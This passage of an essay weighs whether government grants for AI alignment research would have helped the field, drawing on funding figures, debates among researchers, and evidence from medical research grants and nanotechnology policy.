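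A programme officer who words a call for proposals loosely invites researchers to relabel their existing work, while one who asks for measurable results may attract honest, competent work on the less dangerous part of the problem. People who share Wentworth's view of where the danger lies would consider the second outcome a failure, but those who expect measurable failures in today's systems to resemble the later, dangerous ones would consider it a success.

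Another critic pointed to French mathematics. France has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, the best-known prize in mathematics, while the United States, with about five times the population, has won 15. The critic credited France's record largely to its number of permanent, publicly funded posts, and argued that more money and more secure jobs should generally mean more people working on a problem. The critic also said that Wentworth's own research looked much more like mathematics than like cancer research.

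A third participant objected that mathematicians can check a proof, but an alignment paper may contain a flawless proof about a model that has nothing to do with reality. This objection seems right and limits the comparison, but the French example does suggest that the form of public funding matters. A mathematician with a permanent post can spend ten years on a problem without repeatedly persuading a panel to fund the work. NSF's open calls offer nothing like that. Someone who feared dilution could reasonably prefer a few long appointments for carefully chosen people to a large round of three-year projects.

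Wentworth believed that private donors had done better than politicians would have, because they had noticed the problem before it was fashionable and so must have understood it to some extent. The hardest reply for him to answer challenged this belief. One critic, who had talked to funders, said they based most of their decisions on superficial markers and rarely examined the technical details. Another asked why private funders should be any better at telling good alignment research from bad if nobody can do it.

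Wentworth's point about donors has some force for 2016. People who gave money to alignment research then had usually made an effort to learn about it, while an NSF panellist might have been new to the subject. The donors' advantage should have shrunk as the subject became better known and they hired staff to hand out larger sums. The advantage also came from what particular people knew, and a government could have hired a specialist programme manager who had read the same papers and would have had much the same judgement.

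### A field that drifted without the government

Wentworth later argued that, under private funding, most of the field had come to work on problems that are easy rather than problems that matter for survival. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

He explains this with two imaginary beginners. Alice tries to get a model to reveal what it knows, even when somebody has tampered with the sensors that humans use to check. After a few months she sees how hard this is, admits that she is making no progress and leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. He soon has small results to show, so he stays and his funders keep paying, although nobody can measure whether his work has made the world safer. Over hundreds of careers, the field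 fills with people who, like Bob, work on problems that soon produce visible results.

Wentworth mainly blames the field's drift on recruitment through effective altruist student clubs, which he says attracted fairly ordinary science undergraduates. He adds that company leaders favour theories of safety that allow them to keep building. Governments play no part in this explanation, so if he is right, a field can drift badly with private money alone. That supports his account of how weak feedback rewards easy work, but it also makes public funding look more like one of several ways to make the problem bigger than like its cause.

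His remedy even gives public funders a possible role. He wants people with roughly the technical ability of a physicist a few years past a doctorate to work in a community mostly separate from the present field. Public grants already support many such physicists, and NSF can find them.

Plenty of people reject Wentworth's diagnosis. One later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* says he gets checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people on a leading training programme, and that much of what he dismisses is a sensible preference for problems researchers can make progress on. The reviewer also repeats a point relevant to public funding, that in many fields most work is poor, often predictably so, and a few people do good work anyway. A more sympathetic reviewer found the account of drift insightful but thought researchers could also do great work by following their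 curiosity. An organiser of a conference that Wentworth praised called blanket dismissals silly.

### How much crowding would cancel the gain

Dilution can lower a field's average quality while increasing the amount of good work in it. An invented example shows how much damage crowding must do before the field is worse off.

Suppose 100 people work on the core problem of alignment. A public programme adds 400 newcomers, of whom 40 also do core work. The number of core researchers rises to 140, but their share of the field falls from 100% to 28%. A visitor to a conference would conclude that the field had got worse. Yet if all core researchers are equally productive, total core work falls only if crowding cuts each one's output by more than about 29%, since 100 is about 29% less than 140. In a 40-hour week, that means losing more than 11 hours to reading weak papers, answering bad reviews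 and searching for colleagues.

Displacement changes the result much more than crowding does. If 30 of the original 100 move to topics easier to fund, 110 core researchers remain. Losing 9% of each researcher's time, or less than four hours a week, then cancels the gain.

| Newcomers doing core work | Original researchers displaced | Core researchers afterwards | Share of the field | Fall in productivity that cancels the gain |
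|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 140 | 28% | 29% |
| 40 | 30 | 110 | 22% | 9% |
| 20 | 0 | 120 | 24% | 17% |
| 20 | 30 | 90 | 18% | None needed: the field has already lost |
| 4 | 0 | 104 | 21% | 4% |

The first row closely matches one of Wentworth's conclusions. He was confident that a large amount of undiscriminating funding would do at most about a tenth of the good expected from simply multiplying the field. In this row the field grows by 400% and core work by 40%, which is exactly a tenth and still a gain. Wentworth accepted that a gain was possible. He was much less sure whether the overall result would be good or bad, leaving aside the effect on AI's general progress.

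The example treats researchers as interchangeable, and they aren't. If a handful of people produce most of the important ideas, the damage depends heavily on whether they are among the 30 who leave. People with a strong view of the problem and a private donor are probably the least likely to leave, which should limit the losses. A junior researcher who needs a university job is more likely to go. The example also covers only a few years. If the field's standards are captured, the next 400 newcomers learn from the last 400, and the share who do core work could fall from a tenth to a hundredth.

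### Grants that speed up AI

Wentworth was confident that public funding would do harm largely because of a different worry, that it would help make AI more powerful. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, raised a similar concern in April 2023 in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023). His personal view was that the US government should fund specific kinds of research on alignment, interpretability and model testing. But he warned that if officials did not specify those kinds well enough, the money could widen the gap between what AI systems can do and what anyone knows about controlling them.

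If a safety grant brought good alignment methods forward by six months and more capable systems forward by nine, researchers would know more at any given date than they would have without the grant. But they would need the methods nine months sooner and get them only six months sooner, so on balance they would lose three months.

Muehlhauser did not think all safety funding needed such careful wording. He expected even the broadest programme of research on protecting AI models from theft to help. Better security does not make a model more capable, whereas finding better ways to get a model to do what people want often improves it as a product, and companies with better products can raise more money to build the next model.

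He was warier of general public spending on AI research. A year earlier he had weakly favoured it, but he now leaned weakly towards thinking it would do more harm than good, partly because it would probably bring powerful AI sooner. He said more analysis could change his mind again. He also guessed that a national research cloud, which would give many more researchers access to large computers, would be unhelpful because it would speed up AI in general and let more people train dangerously large models. He did not oppose public alignment research, and his employer was paying for part of NSF's first safety programme at the time.

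Habryka suspected that respected research on the dangers of very powerful AI could encourage a race to build it, whereas supporters of public funding count respectability as a benefit. He thought it plausible that publishing even *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about those dangers, had done harm, though he said he was still confused about the question.

A reader of Murphy's appeal compared the danger to that of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it, and which the US government has partly funded. Similarly, an alignment researcher might train a model to deceive people in order to test ways of catching it. The reader expected most of NSF's money to go to pointless work and a little to very valuable work, which would most likely lower the risk from AI. The reader still leaned slightly against the campaign because the bad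 outcomes seemed much larger than the good ones.

The risk of speeding up AI also depends on the amount of funding. Ten million dollars a year would have transformed the alignment field of 2016, but it probably wouldn't have noticeably changed the pace of AI, because companies were already spending far more than that on making AI more capable. At a billion dollars a year, with most of it going to machine learning laboratories that had relabelled their work as alignment research, the risk would have been serious.

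A single result can still have a large effect. In 2017, privately funded safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. The method advanced alignment because it let people teach a goal they could not write down. OpenAI later used it to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. A public funder who wanted to avoid such results would have had to reject some of the best alignment research of the period.

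## The case that it would have made little difference

Some people doubt that a lack of money held alignment research back. They argue that private donors could already pay for every good project, and that the AI systems most worth studying did not exist yet. If they are right, an NSF programme in 2016 or 2020 would have produced little more than some extra papers, and supporters and critics of public funding are both wrong to assume that it would have changed the field.

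### More money than applicants

One commenter on *Action* noted that the NSF programme Murphy's volunteers hoped to influence was worth $12.5 million, and was confident that private funders could have paid for $170 million of high-quality proposals if researchers had somehow produced them. Oliver Habryka agreed that even a large contribution from NSF would not have raised total funding by much.

Estimates of donors' wealth seemed to support this. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) put the money committed to effective altruist causes at about $46 billion and the number of active members at about 7,400. The article illustrated the "funding overhang" with deliberately rough numbers. A $50 billion fund could pay out $1 billion a year indefinitely. If donors employed 30% of 7,500 people at $100,000 each, that would cost $225 million a year, leaving $775 million. The same calculation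 for 2015, with $10 billion and 2,500 people, leaves $125 million.

But the $46 billion was for every cause the movement supports, including global health, and much of it was the paper value of shares. FTX's founders accounted for $16.5 billion, and 80,000 Hours warned that the value of their company could easily fall by 80%. Donors were giving away about $420 million a year, and roughly $40 million of that went to reducing risks from AI.

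The importance of $12.5 million depends heavily on the year. The figures below cover somewhat different funders and activities, so only the broad trend is reliable.

| Year | Private money for AI safety | $12.5 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $6.56 million | 191% |
| 2019 | About $40 million | 31% |
| 2022 | Over $100 million from the two largest funders | About 12% |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected from the largest funder | About 1% |

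The NSF programme would have been a modest addition to the field's budget in 2022, but the same sum would have nearly tripled that budget in 2016, when good proposals were going unfunded. The comments on *Action* are evidence about 2022, so they can't show that the field had enough money six years earlier.

### How long the abundance lasted

Habryka expected the abundance to continue because money was growing faster than the number of people who could use it. The commenter who compared the sums thought donors would pull out only if they found compelling reasons not to fund AI safety.

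Within a year donors had much less to give, for reasons unrelated to the merits of AI safety. FTX collapsed, and Open Philanthropy's available assets roughly halved during 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell. The assets later recovered about half of that loss, according to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024). Open Philanthropy had expected FTX's Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Losing the fund cut Open Philanthropy's forecast of donor spending on global catastrophic risks by more than half.

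Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in this area and then raised its standards. To set the new standard, staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made over 18 months for work on AI, pandemics and building the effective altruism movement (Karnofsky 2023, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*). About 40% of the money would have qualified outright, and another 30% under certain conditions. Karnofsky wrote that the rest had not been bad grants. Other funders had less money, and there were more good applicants than before.

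By mid-2023 the situation had reversed, according to John Wentworth's post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, which prompted his argument about public funding. He had heard that one grant round received far more promising applications than it could fund, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants, was short of money. His information came from casual conversations, and he did not know whether the shortage would last.

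Some who replied thought the main shortage was of something other than money. One had asked Open Philanthropy's staff, who said they had too few qualified people to assess grants. Another answered that a funder that raises its standards because less money is available is acting as if money is the limit.

Both could be right, because the funders differed in size. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging $38,000. A small fund can run out of money while a large one runs out of staff time. An NSF programme would have done little for the Long-Term Future Fund's applicants, many of whom worked outside universities.

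Habryka's forecast therefore proved wrong within about a year, and Murphy's warning was right. That weakens the case against a public programme in 2022, because NSF would have made its awards in 2023, just as private money became tight.

### What was scarce in 2026

Private money has since become plentiful again. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The head of this work writes in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on the funder's impact. The funder can also move quickly. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, whereas an NSF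 call takes about ten months to produce an award.

A member of Coefficient Giving's staff made a similar point in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimating that each new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year. A commenter found this puzzling and named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. The staff member replied that an organisation might want money from other donors, might have plans that fell below the funder's standard, or might be waiting for someone to assess it. Good projects can go without money even when a funder has plenty, and Coefficient Giving itself has called efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded" in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*.

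Donors may soon have far more to give. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the AI company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the pledges are voluntary and can be revoked. Nobody knows how much of the money would go to alignment. It would be rash to count it before the donors have sold their shares, as it was to count FTX's billions in 2021.

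People who think money made little difference can fairly cite a shortage of people in 2026 as well as in early 2022. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds a good supply of junior technical researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. In 2023 the SERI MATS summer training programme had 460 applicants and accepted about 60. It cost less than $1 million, so *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* suggests that mentors and leaders were scarcer than money. But a shortage of people may result from a shortage of money several years earlier.

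A student who started a doctorate on a public grant in 2017 could have been one of those mentors by now. If a programme had admitted 20 students a year from 2017 and each had taken five years, about 100 would have graduated by 2026. Even if only a quarter had stayed in alignment, that would be 25 experienced researchers in a field where one summer programme turned away 400 people. Anyone who says that money would have made little difference in 2016 has to believe that these students could not have found decent supervisors or would have ended up in alignment anyway.

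### Research that could have waited

The other argument is that earlier funding would have come too soon to help much. In 2016 nobody could experiment on a chatbot that gave plausible but false answers or an AI agent that cheated on a programming task. Researchers had to guess what powerful systems would look like, and much of what they learned might not apply to the real ones.

Ord made a general version of this argument in 2014, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He compared planning for distant risks to being short-sighted, because the details are hard to make out from far away. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that engineers build another kind, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools make it easy to solve. Ord thought specific research could plausibly have less than a tenth of the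 value if done early rather than later.

Other early work gains value from being early. Ord gave three examples:

- setting a course, since a field that is heading the wrong way loses more the longer it continues
- improving skills and institutions, which people can then use for longer
- growth, such as recruiting people who go on to recruit others

He thought work on growth or direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done early. He also warned that very fast growth might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse, which is close to what critics mean by dilution.

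A doctoral grant pays for both kinds of work. Suppose a student spends five years on a theory that proves mostly irrelevant, then ten years on problems that matter. If the early work counts for a tenth of its value, as in Ord's discount, the doctorate produces the equivalent of half a year of useful research and the later career produces ten years. Someone who looked only at the papers from the grant would conclude that it had achieved almost nothing. Ord also allowed that some early research might be worth doing to give the subject academic credibility, which is what supporters wanted from NSF.

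Ord's advice also depended on how much time was left. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading AI researchers. That left about 25 to 35 years from 2014 before most of the risk would arrive, so he suggested putting more effort into direction, skills and growth over the next decade, then moving towards research on specific risks. Coefficient Giving now thinks AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years. If it does, the best time for direct research came much sooner than Ord expected, and such research was less premature in 2016 than it looked.

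### Research that takes years in sequence

Another of Ord's reasons to start early, and the one he was least sure of, was that some research has to happen in stages, like building the floors of a skyscraper. Nate Soares of MIRI later made this idea the centre of his view of alignment.

Soares gave a simplified example in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If very powerful AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces. That is fatal even if the researchers get all 900 person-years of divisible work in return. Soares thought that experiments on the behaviour of existing systems were fairly easy to divide, but that finding the right concepts for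 thinking about minds and goals was harder to divide. It might require a new generation of researchers who grew up with the old concepts and saw what was wrong with them.

The costs in this example favour the view that early public funding would have mattered little. At $300,000 per person-year, the divisible work would cost $270 million. Coefficient Giving committed more than that to AI safety, security and training in August 2026 alone, so a rich funder could make up for a late start. (Money may not be enough. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research also depends on having ways to divide the work and combine the results.) The sequential work would need only four people at a time, or $1.2 million a year. FHI and MIRI were already spending more than that in 2014.

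Nobody knew which four people to pay. If only one researcher in ten chooses a productive direction, a funder needs to pay 40 to get four who do, at a cost of $12 million a year, which is about the size of the NSF programme in the 2022 debate. Soares believed that gifted alignment researchers tend to pursue their own directions and can't do much to speed each other up. If so, paying more people mainly increases the number of attempts.

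The value of more attempts depends on how much they differ. If their results follow a bell curve, going from 10 attempts to 20 raises the expected best result only from about 1.5 to 1.9 standard deviations above average. If a few attempts are vastly better than the rest, doubling the number can nearly double the expected value of the best one. One reader of Soares simulated a case like this and found that the value of the best attempt grew roughly linearly with the number of attempts. In that case, early public money would have been valuable if the panels were willing to back 40 people with 40 unusual ideas.

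Soares's numbers also imply a limit on what an early start could achieve. A 25-year project that began in 2016 would end in 2041. If the dangerous systems arrive around 2030, only projects that take less than about 14 years would finish in time.

### What became of the work of 2016 to 2020

Early alignment research is a partial test of this view. The four lines of work below were among the best known of the period, and none of them came from a public call for alignment research.

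| Work | Who paid | What researchers studied | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | OpenAI's donors and Google, through DeepMind | Video games and simulated robots | Companies still use it to train chatbots |
| Debate | OpenAI, at first with donors' money | Images of digits, then arguments between people | Still mainly a research topic |
| Early circuit-level interpretability | OpenAI, by then with outside investors | An image classifier from 2014 | An active field with uses in testing models |
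| Agent foundations | MIRI's donors, including Open Philanthropy | Mathematical models of ideal reasoners | A few small groups, with little use in training |

Learning from human preferences is the clearest case of early work that lasted. Researchers developed the method without a chatbot, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT. In experiments in 2017, researchers showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which behaviour was better. They trained one model to predict the answers and another to behave in ways the first predicted people would prefer. With about 900 comparisons, less than an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

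Public money could hardly have produced that result sooner. A call for proposals in early 2016 would have led to awards around the end of the year, and the paper came out the following June. Governments had, though, funded some of the academics who taught simple agents with human feedback in the late 2000s. Private money also had drawbacks. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* thinks that grant looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

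Debate fits the timing argument better. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who might then be able to assess answers too difficult to check alone. No system could yet argue in ordinary language, so they tried the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels. It named the right digit 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% of the time when two competing debaters chose them. The experiment provided little evidence about how debate would work in words.

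Yet researchers worked around the missing systems by using people as debaters. In 2020 they reported that a dishonest debater could build an argument so complicated that an honest opponent could not find the flaw. Irving and others were still working on that problem in 2025. Universities often lacked computing power, but experiments with human debaters need very little of it. They need volunteers and patient judges, and a public grant in 2019 could have paid for many more such experiments.

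Interpretability is the best candidate for a missed opportunity. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published their work on circuits, which studied a network that Google researchers had released in 2014. They traced, for instance, how it recognised a car by combining detectors for windows and wheels. University groups could have run the same network on modest equipment years earlier. In 2022, Murphy was still saying that the subject needed many more people. The details about car detectors matter little now, but the approach carried over to language models, and Anthropic has used later versions to examine its models before release.

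Agent foundations, the study of how an ideal reasoner should behave, did not depend on existing systems. In 2016 MIRI published a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Researchers still cite it, but it has had little influence on how companies train AI. MIRI now focuses mainly on policy and public communication. Soares would count agent foundations as work that needs decades, so its small effect by 2026 doesn't show whether it was worth funding.

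The timing argument therefore holds for only some of the early research. Two of the four lines of research led to methods now in use, and researchers developed both on systems available by 2017. The early researchers also stayed in the field, as Ord would have predicted. In 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to a new alignment organisation led by Irving.

Private funders chose to support the work in all four examples. The examples show that the field could produce useful ideas without a public programme, but they can't be compared with the projects that nobody funded, because those left no record.

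### Where the positions disagree about the facts

Much of the disagreement comes down to a few questions that evidence could help to answer:

- Were capable people unable to find money for alignment between 2016 and 2020? Supporters can point to the unfunded proposals of 2015. The evidence of plenty comes mostly from 2021 and 2022.
- Do scientists who accept targeted grants change what they study? Supporters need a good number of them to do so, while critics expect most to change only the description.
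- Would reviewers from neighbouring subjects have picked work on the core problem, or safer and more familiar projects?
- Would the students have stayed in alignment, and how many of them would have joined anyway once ChatGPT appeared?
- Would private donors have found something else useful to pay for if NSF had taken over some of their grantees? If not, public money would have added little.
- How much of the research has to happen in sequence? The more there is, the less a funder can make up for lost years by spending heavily later.
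- Would newcomers have drawn existing researchers away from the core problem or taken over the field's standards? Critics expect both, and anyone who thinks the money would have made little difference has to expect neither.

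## Whether targeted grants redirect scientists: evidence from other sciences

When a funder offers grants for a particular subject, scientists can switch to it, describe their existing work in its terms, or ignore the call. Nobody knows which they would have done if offered alignment grants in 2016. The best measurements come from medicine, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) often names subjects it wants studied and keeps records of who applied.

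### The price of moving a medical researcher

Scientists can propose almost anything through the NIH's open grant route. The agency also issues requests for applications, which ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* describes as one-time competitions for work on particular diseases, populations or methods. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change research direction.

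Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, compared 453 requests from 2006 to 2009 with the publication records of NIH applicants. A request was typically worth $2 million to $3 million. For each scientist and request, Myers scored how closely the request resembled the scientist's earlier work and checked whether the scientist applied.

The effect of money is hard to isolate in such data. A large prize attracts scientists, but each of them expects it to attract rivals too, and some stay away for that reason. Anyone who ignores the rivals will conclude that scientists care less about money than they do. Myers therefore began by predicting how many competitors each scientist would expect, and then estimated the model that Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, sets out for students:

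P = α + σS + φM + δN + ε

P is the chance that a scientist applies, S is the similarity between the request and the scientist's past work, M is the money on offer, and N is the expected number of rivals. The constant α is a baseline, and ε covers everything else. If S falls by one unit, the funder must offer σ/φ more money to keep P the same.

Similarity of subject mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers puts the "elasticity of science" at about 0.1, so 10% more expected money buys a change of about 1% in similarity. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of the study. In that version, moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers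 considers a small change of subject, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

This supports the critics' prediction about who applies. Most people who answer a call for proposals already work close to its subject, and a modest budget increase will not attract many from more distant fields.

But Myers also found that scientists who won targeted grants changed direction significantly, and that the change lasted. Applications to the targeted requests were less similar to the scientists' earlier work than applications through the open route. The requests don't seem to have targeted subjects that were already fashionable, so the winners probably wouldn't all have moved there anyway. Targeted grants also led to at least as many publications as open ones. Myers concludes that these grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost of steering.

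Two limits of this evidence matter for the dispute over relabelling. First, a similarity score depends on the terms scientists use, so someone who adopts a call's vocabulary in paper after paper could appear to have moved further than they have. Second, the estimates apply to NIH requests at the scale of those years. A call that tried to create a field from almost nothing would have had far fewer scientists in related areas to attract.

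Scientists may have good reasons to stick with their subjects. One study found a "pivot penalty", in which the impact of scientists' research falls as they move further from their past subjects. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of the study, praises the data but argues that the study neglects the benefits of moving. It also suggests other explanations for the pattern, such as changes in what journals want and the time rewards take to arrive.

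### Why a funder might pay it

If moving scientists is so expensive, a funder needs some reason to think scientists have chosen the wrong subjects. The economist Daron Acemoglu offered one in a 2011 model with two technologies. People will pay for improvements to one of them today, while the other is worthless now but may be what everyone wants later.

As an invented example, suppose a successful improvement is worth 1.2 units whenever there is demand for it. There is a 50% chance that demand switches to the alternative technology in the next period, and a 50% chance that a rival overtakes the scientist's improvement before then. A scientist who improves today's technology earns 1.2 now and can expect another 0.3 later (1.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), for a total of 1.5. One who improves the alternative can expect only the 0.3, a fifth as much.

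Society gets more out of both technologies than the scientist does, because it benefits no matter who gets the credit. A rival who overtakes the scientist starts from the scientist's improvement and raises it to 1.44. That adds 0.36 to each total, bringing today's technology to 1.86 and the alternative to 0.66. The alternative is worth more than a third as much to society as today's technology, so scientists left to themselves will neglect it. The gap grows as competition increases.

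Alignment research in 2016 resembled the alternative technology, since it would become valuable only if AI systems became much more capable. The model assumes that early work is useful when demand arrives, but people who think such research was premature deny this. Myers adds that people also differ in their forecasts and tastes, and that high switching costs have the benefit of keeping some scientists in unfashionable subjects that later turn out to matter.

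A funder who names a subject also gets results in other subjects. Myers describes a study of NIH spending by Pierre Azoulay and three colleagues. Reviewers score each application, but NIH funds applications by rank, so some areas receive more money than their scores would suggest. The economists treated the extra money as a windfall and counted the patents that followed. An extra $10 million led to about 2.3 more company patents, and half of all the extra patents were for diseases other than the one NIH had meant to fund.

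If AI research spills over as readily as medical research does, money for robustness might have helped alignment even if nobody had intended it to, and money for alignment would have helped companies build more capable systems. The medical study can't show how large either effect would have been.

### How reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas

The effect of a targeted grant depends on reviewers as well as applicants, because reviewers decide who gets the money. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) used a real grant competition at an American medical school to test how reviewers' own expertise affects their scores.

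The competition invited ideas about endocrine disease, which affects the body's hormones. It attracted 150 short proposals, each by a single author. The twelve best won $2,500 each and shaped a later round worth $1 million. The economists recruited 142 reviewers from the school's faculty, some of whom had published on the disease while others had no connection with it. Each reviewer rated the likely impact of 15 randomly chosen proposals on a scale of 1 to 10. Reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

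The economists measured the distance between a proposal and its reviewer by comparing the proposal's keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers. They measured novelty by counting how many pairs of keywords in a proposal had never appeared together in PubMed, a database that then held some 21 million medical articles.

Reviewers were harsher on work they knew well. Those whose expertise was furthest from a proposal scored it about one point higher than those whose expertise was closest. Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, so distance itself must have caused the difference. The economists think this is because specialists notice more faults. Ranking the 150 proposals by the closest experts' scores alone would have moved the average proposal about 32 places.

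With other features held constant, the most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Nearly all of this penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

The novelty result is weaker than the distance result. The economists could not assign novelty at random, so they had to adjust for the author's record, the topic, and the length and layout of the proposal, which they could do for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. Without those adjustments, the penalty shrinks to a quarter of a point, which is small enough to be chance. They also admit that very novel proposals may actually be worse on average. But in Switzerland, researchers with a record of novel work have also received lower ratings and fewer grants from a leading public programme, even though they were more likely to apply.

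An alignment call in 2016 would have sent most proposals to reviewers from other subjects, and Boudreau and colleagues give some reason to think those reviewers would have been generous. A roboticist might have judged a proposal on value learning less harshly than someone at MIRI, while specialists would have criticized a routine project on noisy images heavily. But when the economists estimated the effects of novelty and distance from the reviewer's field together, novelty lowered scores by 2.8 points and distance raised them by 1.5. If both estimates are right, the most novel proposals would still have lost more than a point.

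Generous reviewers from outside the field would have given bad alignment proposals high scores too. To fund the good ones, a programme officer would have needed the few specialists available, and would have had to allow for their harsher marking when comparing their scores with those of other reviewers.

### Longer grants and permanent posts

A funder can also change a grant's terms without changing its subject. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared ordinary NIH grantees with investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder. NIH grantees had short review cycles, promised results in advance, and were unlikely to have their grants renewed if their projects failed. The Institute gave its investigators more time and freedom. According to the science blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), the economists studied 73 life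 scientists whom the Institute had chosen between 1993 and 1995, tracking their work until 2006.

These scientists were already stars, so a simple comparison with the average grantee would have been misleading. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to NIH scientists whose earlier records resembled those of the Institute's investigators, and compared how much each group's work changed after the appointments. The Institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the NIH scientists and moved into newer lines of research.

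The blog Nintil calls the effect "huge" and perhaps too good to be true. The Institute may have been good at picking people who were about to do their best work, which adjusting for past papers would not correct for. Nintil also points out that the Institute funds a narrow elite, and that Azoulay himself was unsure how far its model could be expanded.

Permanent employment also seems to matter. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked a national sample of American academics how hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths would change their plans. Longer grants made people more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer and larger grants both made researchers less concerned with speed. These are survey answers, and academics may take fewer risks with a real grant than they say they would.

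If the answers are honest, five-year grants would not have been enough to get young alignment researchers to take risks in 2016. Most of them had no tenure, so they would have needed publications before their next job application however long the grant lasted. NSF could have offered long grants to established professors who wanted to change subject, but Myers's work on switching costs suggests that attracting them would have been expensive.

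### What happened to nanotechnology

Oliver Habryka cited nanotechnology as a field that government money had derailed, an example often used by people who fear dilution. In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman predicted that people would one day arrange individual atoms as they liked. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines called assemblers that would do this by joining molecules together. They could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers.

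Drexler was the main promoter of nanotechnology and also one of the first people to worry about it, warning that machines able to copy themselves might get out of control. Promoting a technology while worrying about it is also familiar to alignment researchers.

Meanwhile, other scientists were learning to work at very small scales. In 1985, chemists discovered football-shaped carbon molecules, nicknamed buckyballs. Five years later, IBM researchers spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms. NSF started its first programme for research at this scale in 1991, with about $6 million, according to *Too Little, Too Late?* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005). In 2000, the government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative across several agencies, with $270 million. By 2004, annual funding was $961 million.

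President Clinton announced the Initiative in January 2000, and President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which gave it a basis in law, in December 2003. But Bennett and Sarewitz date the Act to 2004, and Luke Muehlhauser, in a later history, says Bush created the Initiative in 2003. The 2000 date matters because the Initiative's leaders had sided against Drexler well before Congress passed the Act.

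The money coincided with a large increase in the use of the prefix "nano". Bennett and Sarewitz counted its appearances in the titles of papers and NSF grants.

| Period | Papers a year with "nano" in the title | NSF grants with "nano" in the title |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 to 1990 | 200 to 400 | Low tens |
| 1991 | 1,677 | Low tens |
| 2003 | 23,015 | Almost 600 |

They thought some of this was "almost certainly" opportunism by scientists who had relabelled existing work, but that much of it reflected new instruments and new science. The counts can't separate the two, and they include some papers unrelated to nanotechnology, because a title about nanosecond lasers also contains the prefix.

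The number of papers jumped from 378 in 1990 to 1,677 in 1991. Bennett and Sarewitz attribute this to the growing interest of federal funders, but NSF's programme began only in 1991, and scientists can't win a grant, run experiments and publish the results within a few months. Scientists may have changed their titles in anticipation of funding, or the way the index recorded papers may have changed. The number of papers then rose about 24% a year until 2003. Most of that period came before the Initiative, which therefore can't have started the trend.

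Drexler's programme gained almost nothing from the boom. Mikhail Roco, the NSF official who directed the Initiative, and Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, were both strongly hostile to his ideas. Smalley argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too thick to place single atoms, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells build with molecules but don't use fingers.

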